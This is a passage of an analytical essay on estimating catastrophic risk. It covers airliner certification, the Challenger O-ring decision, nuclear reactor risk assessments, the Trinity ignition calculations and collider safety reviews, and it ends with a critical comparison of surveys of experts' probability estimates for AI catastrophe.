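Airliners nevertheless crash about as rarely as the calculations predict. Downer argues that this is because regulators don't really depend on the calculations. They know how earlier airliners performed, check that a new one differs only slightly, and expect it to do about as well. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. The industry's accident investigations are also unusually thorough. After the Comet crashes in the 1950s, for example, investigators found that cracks had spread from the corners of the squarish windows, a weakness that pressure tests had missed. Airliner windows now have rounded corners as a result.

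Large fleets fly enough hours to check some failure probabilities directly. The target for all catastrophic system faults in an airliner combined is one in 10 million per hour, which takes 30 million failure-free hours to confirm. A thousand planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly that many hours in ten years. The same fleet would need 1,000 years to confirm a rate of one in a billion for a single fault, so even in aviation, flight records support the total much better than the separate figures engineers add up to reach it.

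Downer's test case is Concorde, whose wings, alloys, speed and altitude were so unusual that the record of other planes was little guide to its reliability. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, and he concludes that it was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. But a single crash in that many flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. Small changes can also be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX was the latest version of a design from the 1960s, but Boeing had added software that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and had assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. Two of these planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

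### Challenger

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The designers intended the outer ring as a backup, but in 1982 NASA stopped counting it as one because the joint could flex at ignition and open a gap that the outer ring might not close. Cold weather could impair both rings at once, because cold rubber springs back more slowly.

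Hot gas had damaged or leaked past rings on several flights, and the leak was especially bad in January 1985, on the coldest launch until then. That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, urged his managers to put a team on the problem at once. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he wrote that they otherwise risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities".

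On the evening of 27 January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued against launching Challenger the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. Thiokol formally advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Price (2023), uses the case in an argument about AI. It reports that one NASA official said he was "appalled" and another asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the data were inconclusive, though some pointed in the wrong direction, and that NASA wanted the company to reassess them. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, put on their "management hats", overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead.

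The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). A joint in the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the recent trouble with the rings, Thiokol's written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that blaming a few bad managers is too simple. Engineers as well as managers had approved earlier flights with damaged rings, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal.

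No one gave a probability in the argument that evening. In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, calculated one from the data available before the launch. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, and about 2% at 60°F. By their estimate, the crew faced a risk similar to that of passengers on the plane in the comparison.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, collected estimates from people at NASA and its contractors in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. On management's figure, NASA could expect to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. The launch site's safety officer had counted 121 failures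 in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable figure for a mature rocket, which makes about 1 in 25 for a shuttle with two boosters. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Feynman also objected to how officials reasoned from past flights. Gas had once burned a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But a safety factor means spare strength in a part that is working as designed. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The rings were not supposed to burn at all, and since nobody understood why they burned more on some flights than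 others, nobody could predict how deep the next burn would be. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from the first safe shot in Russian roulette.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Earlier rockets, allowing for two boosters | about 1 in 25 | 5.4 |
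| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

The chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'. The full record therefore all but rules out the managers' figure and fits the engineers' well.

But the record is an average over a programme that changed a good deal. NASA later drew on 30 years of experience to reconstruct the risk of each flight. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight. Slightly different figures in collectSPACE put it at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. On those figures, the 24 flights before Challenger had only about a 7% chance of all returning safely, so either the crews were lucky or the reconstruction slightly overstates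 the risk. In either case, the engineers had probably underestimated the early danger too.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle became little safer over its first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main causes of risk. The risk fell substantially only after the loss of Challenger and again after the loss of Columbia in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam had broken off and punctured the wing. Between the two accidents, NASA changed how workers applied the foam in order to stop using Freon. Benjamin and colleagues report that this change raised the total risk by about 80%.

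### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT published WASH-1400, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group approved of the method but said that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and that the team had greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

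The observed rate of core melts has been higher than predicted, but how much higher depends on what one counts and when.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, up to Chernobyl (1986) | 2 | about 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| World, up to about 2014 | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, counting each melted Fukushima reactor | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
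| World, up to 2026 | 3 | just over 20,000 | 1 in 7,000 |

Benjamin and colleagues use the first two rows to conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the prediction. Downer quotes two later studies of the record, one giving 1 serious meltdown in 3,000 reactor-years and the other a range from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,600. Counts made just after an accident tend to give a high rate, and the rate has since fallen because no core has melted after 2011.

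Even if WASH-1400 was right, there was about a 4% probability of three or more accidents happening by chance in 15,000 reactor-years. Counting the three Fukushima reactors as separate accidents would lower that to 0.1%, but it would repeat the mistake about the pumps, since one tsunami disabled all three. The record is good but not conclusive evidence that the prediction was too low.

Defenders of nuclear power reply that the world total mixes very different machines. WASH-1400 dealt with American plants. Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, and its operators had disabled safety systems to run a test. Fukushima's owners had built it too low for the tsunamis on that coast. American reactors alone have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. This reply is partly fair, but one accident in that time is compatible with a true rate anywhere from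 about one in 700 reactor-years to one in 150,000, so the American record doesn't confirm the prediction either. Downer adds that anyone who excludes accidents at other kinds of reactor when judging a design must also exclude those reactors' years of safe operation. Some of the reactors were also similar. Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants that Rasmussen's team analysed, has boiling-water reactors of the same General Electric family as the ones that melted down at Fukushima.

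Blaming the operators is a weaker defence of these estimates. People run every reactor, so a failure probability that leaves out their worst mistakes doesn't apply to any real plant.

### What the number certifies

Benjamin and colleagues offer a more interesting defence of WASH-1400. They classify only Fukushima as an accident of a known kind. Three Mile Island became serious mainly because the control room's instruments misled the operators, and Chernobyl because operators took dangerous actions that assessments of the time didn't cover. That leaves one accident of a known kind in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted 1 in 20,000. A match based on one accident is weak evidence, but it illustrates that an engineering failure probability means only that the failures the engineers listed, combined under their assumptions, add up to less than the limit. The figure leaves out failures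 they didn't think of, the chance of an error in the analysis itself and, in many assessments, mistakes in design and software.

An incomplete list of dangers can still be very useful for deciding what to fix, because engineers can rank the dangers correctly even when they get the total risk wrong. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had worried about most. The accident at Three Mile Island later began with a small leak and human error. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, describe NASA's assessment as a way to identify what contributes most to the risk, so that managers can reduce it.

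The risk that engineers' calculations miss is often larger than the risk they capture. Just before Challenger, according to Benjamin and colleagues, the shuttle's real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment could have shown. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in great haste, the initial risk was about ten times the known risk. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. The margin ranges from about the size of the calculated risk, for a familiar design built without hurry, to nine times that size, for new technology built under extreme time pressure by an organisation that puts cost or schedule well ahead of safety.

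A plane with a 10% chance of crashing on a two-hour flight has about 500,000 times the risk set by the aviation target. Even if that target were too optimistic by a factor of 10,000, as the NASA managers' figure apparently was for the early shuttle flights, the plane would still be 50 times as dangerous as a normal one.

They matter much more to anyone who wants to license AI based on a calculated probability. *Affirmative safety* gives an example limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, with no time period. In the conditions that call for the largest margin, the probabilities of the dangers a developer knew about would have to total less than 1 in a million. A regulator would also need to check the evidence behind the figure, since NASA's managers claimed the same 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle.

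## What did scientists do when an experiment might have destroyed the world?

NASA could eventually compare its estimates with its actual record, but nobody would be left to record an experiment that destroyed the world. Scientists therefore have to estimate that risk by argument before the experiment, and a run of safe experiments is weaker evidence than usual. Physicists have faced this problem at least twice, before the first nuclear explosion and before starting up two large particle colliders.

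### Trinity and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but its heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, or join together. The energy released might then set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory.

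Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, had meanwhile worked on the problem. He later told the journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". But according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the physicists could not rule out ignition because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

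Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, though Konopinski had done calculations on it at Los Alamos during the war. They compared how fast hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy. It loses energy because the nuclei heat the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Where the three did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough.

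Even on these assumptions, the loss always exceeded the gain. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the "safety factor", shrank as the temperature rose, but it was still about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb could have brought the ratio that low, because heating enough air to that temperature would take roughly a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, even if none were wasted. In the 1950s, experiments at Oak Ridge showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

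The three still conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had written to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because Trinity required a longer extrapolation from known facts. Before the Trinity test, Fermi had jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said that he never thought about it while watching the test, and worried only that the bomb might not go off.

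### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance that the bomb would destroy the world was more than about three in a million. The calculation gave slightly less, so the work went on. (Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, about nine times smaller.)

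Bethe denied that any such calculation existed. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 the physicist Adrian Kent asked him about the figure while working on *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

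Bethe's two explanations differ on whether Compton gave Buck a figure. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. But Compton died in 1962, and the article had attracted little attention, so his silence is fairly weak evidence.

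On either explanation, the figure of three in a million is not evidence about the physics. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had compared two rates of energy flow, and nobody could derive such a probability from that comparison. If Compton did say it, he was stating how much risk he would accept in a war against a country he feared was building the same bomb. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so his limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. One test at that limit would carry as much risk as Stuart Russell's looser limit for AI allows over 300 years. The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a proposed measure of AI risk the "Compton constant".

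Some scientists at the time thought that even a very small risk needed a better justification. In 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of exploding the oceans looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He worried less about the explosion itself than about the public turning against science if it learned how casually scientists had treated the question.

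### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists had speculated that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. If so, a small lump of this matter, a "strangelet", might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

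The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable at ordinary pressure, and very small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm. The collider would have to be able to make a strangelet, and the strangelet would have to be negatively charged. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and remain harmless, like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process until it had consumed the Earth.

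Busza and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely. Strangelets are cold compared with RHIC's extremely hot collisions, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. In a model that deliberately overstated the chance, one negatively charged strangelet of a typical size formed per 10<sup>46</sup> collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one would be about 2 × 10<sup>−35</sup>.

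They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include fast-moving heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about 5 billion years and have caused about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei with enough energy to be relevant. Most strangelets made there would break up as they hit the rock, which weakens the evidence by a factor of about a million and leaves the equivalent of 10<sup>22</sup> RHIC collisions. Since the Moon has survived, dangerous strangelets presumably don't appear much more often than once in 10<sup>22</sup> collisions. The risk from RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions is then at most about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. The bound is much weaker if strangelets can form only at RHIC's full energy, or only in collisions involving nuclei as heavy as gold.

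The Moon's survival gives no useful bound on the risk if strangelets form only at rest relative to the collision, because any formed on the Moon would be moving fast enough to break up. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of making a strangelet must be below 10<sup>−19</sup> per collision. At 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, RHIC's risk is below 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, or 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> over ten years.

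| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron collisions at lower energies | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0.12 |
| Moon, iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 60,000 |
| Moon, very heavy nuclei at lower energies | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 12,000 |
| Exploding stars | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 120 |
| Stars, if strangelets consume them slowly | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 12,000 |

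The last column multiplies each bound by the 6 billion people then alive, as Kent did in his criticism of both groups.

### Kent's limit

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the yearly risk were as high as their bound of 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, a run of that length would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues gave bounds ten times weaker than those in the table, and described one of them, 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspected that they had confused ruling out a high probability of disaster with ruling out a small one.

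These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, so the true risk could be much lower. It could even be zero, since the Moon would also have survived if strangelets cannot exist. Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the exploding-stars bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent did so to test whether the bound was reassuring on its own, not to predict 120 deaths, which would indeed have been absurd. He argued that the test should be whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were exactly at the bound. He was confident that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Since most people consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain, he concluded that the bound was too weak.

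To find a stricter limit, he started with the British target for buried nuclear waste, a risk to the people nearby of less than 1 in a million per year. He assumed that a typical accident would kill about five of them. The expected number of deaths is then 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> a year. For a disaster that kills 6 billion people, the yearly probability with the same expected number of deaths is

(5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) ÷ (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup>.

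The exploding-stars bound, at 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, is about two million times higher than the limit of 10<sup>−15</sup>. Kent thought the limit should be far lower still, because extinction also prevents future lives. If 10 billion people are alive at a time and each lives 100 years, 10<sup>17</sup> people will live during the Earth's remaining billion years. That is ten million times today's population, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10<sup>−22</sup>.

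The derivation uses the stricter of the two British figures for nuclear waste. The other was ten times looser and would give 10<sup>−14</sup>, but the bound would still be 200,000 times too high, rather than two million. A better objection is that Kent's figures leave out the benefits of the research. He accepted that these might justify some risk, but replied that they could not make the risk negligible, and the physicists had claimed that it was.

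Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10<sup>−9</sup> a year. Russell uses a similar comparison for AI, and the exploding-stars bound would meet his looser limit. Kent objected that a natural risk does not justify adding an artificial one. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but nobody would accept that as an excuse for an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year.

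The physicists' stronger reply was that theory alone excluded the disaster. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues dropped their reassuring descriptions of the bounds, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and rested their case on the theoretical arguments. If the chance of making a strangelet is 2 × 10<sup>−35</sup>, RHIC easily meets even Kent's limit of 10<sup>−22</sup>. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) found several ways in which the cosmic-ray bounds could fail, but none of them affected the theoretical arguments. He complained, however, that the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the original version of Busza and colleagues' paper, and that Brookhaven apparently never asked the government to reconsider. Dar and colleagues wrote that theory could not settle the question with the tools available, so they had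 used evidence from stars instead.

### Black holes at CERN

Some people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but the following year a leading physicist questioned the theory that black holes evaporate. CERN then commissioned a new analysis from Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who argued in 2008 that even black holes that didn't evaporate would be harmless. Some would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun destroyed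 the Earth. If the LHC could make faster-growing ones, cosmic rays would have made them too, and they would have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Johnson, a law professor, thinks this history could suggest that CERN was looking for arguments to support a decision it had already made. All five members of the safety group worked in CERN's theory division, and one of CERN's theorists later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". But scientists also change their arguments when they honestly correct mistakes, and the 2008 argument was better than the earlier ones because it did not depend on evaporation.

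CERN also stopped giving the public probabilities. According to Johnson, CERN's chief scientist said officials had instructions to describe the chance of disaster as zero rather than very small. This was partly because people had mistaken Brookhaven's bounds for estimates. But without a number, nobody could compare the risk with a limit.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation of a tiny risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the probability of X is the probability that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the probability that X happens and the argument is flawed. The first of these equals the probability that the argument is sound, P(A),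 multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is, P(X|A). Treating the second in the same way gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion, and we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. A flaw doesn't make the experiment dangerous, so suppose that the chance of catastrophe would then still be only 1 in 1,000. The total is

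(10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

| Risk according to the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 9.99% |

The same correction hardly changes an estimate of 10%. If the argument behind the estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the corrected figure is between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the risk would be if the argument were flawed. An argument about AI is much more likely to be flawed than that, but even with a 50% chance of a flaw, the risk would be at least 5%. To get from 10% down to one in a million, someone would have to be at least 99.999% sure that the argument was flawed.

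Ord and colleagues considered 1 in 1,000 an optimistic guess for the chance of a serious flaw. They cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The exploding-stars argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of a mistake. Los Alamos physicists also made a serious error before the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, when they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected the bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

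The RHIC safety case had a gap. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. We would therefore see that the Earth had survived even if such disasters were common. They repaired the argument using the date the Earth formed. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10<sup>−12</sup> a year.

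The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance were one in a billion in the example instead of 1 in 1,000, the correction would disappear. A physicist could reasonably say that a mistake in the lunar calculation doesn't make strangelets more likely. Ord and colleagues replied that someone should then have to argue for the low figure. Even if the public would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified that. They said their method wouldn't forbid dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. Decision theorists separately dispute whether very small probabilities should count for so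 much.

A second safety argument can greatly reduce the risk if it fails independently of the first. But safety arguments can share a weakness, as the pumps in the flooded basement did. Kent noted that the cosmic-ray bounds rely on some of the theory they are supposed to back up.

The formula also helps reconcile Bethe's view with Compton's. When Bethe called ignition impossible, he was giving the probability if the physics was right. Someone who allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, and a 3 in 1,000 chance of ignition if there was one, would arrive at three in a million. Nothing suggests that Compton did this, but it would have been a sensible way to reach a figure like his.

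### What the physicists did and did not settle in advance

Before the Trinity test, physicists identified one way in which the bomb could destroy the world, understood the forces involved well enough to calculate whether it would happen, and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. People who cite Trinity as a gamble with the world leave out most of this work. An AI company that wanted to follow the physicists' example would need a comparable argument before it trained a dangerous system, and researchers do not yet know how to make one. Hubinger estimates the risk from AI at more than 10%, whereas Bethe told his colleagues in 1942 that a bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

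The physicists set a much poorer example in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Compton apparently chose his limit himself in secret. Brookhaven's director asked for the arguments about whether a disaster could happen but set no limit on its probability, and CERN avoided the question. Kent wanted society to agree on limits well before any such experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to debate whether it met those limits. Johnson doubts that such experts exist in particle physics, because about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and most of the others know them. He suggests that judges who cannot check the physics should look at who made the assessment, what they stood to gain and how many judgement calls it required.

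Agreeing on a limit in advance would also have made it harder to call every result safe. In 1999 one group of physicists was reassured by a bound of 2 in 100 million and another by a bound of 1 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times weaker.

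## What chance of catastrophe do AI experts state, and why do they disagree?

The figures in the public debate about AI catastrophe are people's personal estimates of how likely it is. Nobody can calculate the risk the way the physicists who assessed the Trinity test could calculate how fast hot air loses energy. Well-informed people have given answers from far below 1% to more than 99%. The answers vary partly because of who answers and how the question is worded, and partly because people disagree about how AI will develop.

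### The surveys of 2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the newest large set of forecasts. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions). The panel had about 340 experts and 60 superforecasters when it launched in 2025. The survey for this paper ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

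One question was about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths, though most people could survive. The panel answered under two assumptions. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

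| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% estimate should be quoted with its assumption of fast progress, because the same experts gave 2% for a world with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow into a catastrophe, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

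The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters tend to give much lower odds of extinction than AI experts do, but these answers suggest they aren't complacent about AI in general.

People who work on preventing extinction give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 answers that attendees allowed the organisers to publish had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half were between 14% and 50%, and nine were 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and every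 other cause. It also combined two outcomes that some attendees wanted to separate. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and not necessarily bad.

People who think the risk of extinction is negligible rarely choose a career in preventing it, so this group was likely to give high answers. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. The 25% figure is good evidence of what leading people in that circle believe, but not of what AI experts in general believe.

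Self-selection can be even stronger in the audience for a talk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median estimate among 89 attendees was in the range of 40 to 60%. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

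In July 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 on the present course. Axios reported that the highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, and the lowest was 12.8%, for false information. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreported this as one in five scientists thinking that AI could develop dangerous capabilities, confusing the size of a probability with the number of people who believe in it. According to the article, "catastrophic" covered a million deaths, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is about 800 times higher. The two groups of experts can therefore agree, even though the first group's highest estimate for 2030 is above 20% and the institute's figure is at most 1%.

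### The surveys behind the plane comparison

The "half" and the 10% in the 2023 New York Times essay's plane comparison come from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. AI Impacts emailed about 4,300 researchers, and about 740 (17%) responded. It asked only some of them the question behind these figures, and 162 answered it.

The small number of respondents is a minor problem, and the question's wording matters more. If the 162 were a random sample of the profession, the share of all researchers who would give at least 10% would probably lie between 42% and 58%. But those 162 answered a question about losing control of AI. Another random subset, of 149 people, answered a version about "future AI advances" in general, and their median was 5%. If Harari and colleagues had used that version, half of their engineers would have warned of a 5% chance.

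AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those it reached. Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question, and nearly all also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

| What the 2023 question covered | Answers | Median | Mean |
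|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Long-run effect "extremely bad", such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high in both years. Different people answered each version of the question, so no respondent was being inconsistent. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Perhaps a catastrophe seems more likely when the question describes how it might happen. The mean was lowest when respondents had to weigh good outcomes as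 well as extinction.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. When AI Impacts asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about automating every occupation, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. If rewording a question can move a forecast by 69 years, the difference between extinction risk estimates of 5% and 10% doesn't mean very much.

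The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 70%, for example, the median is 5% and the mean is about 17%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the actual answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, so saying that AI researchers put the risk at 5% leaves out how widely they disagree.

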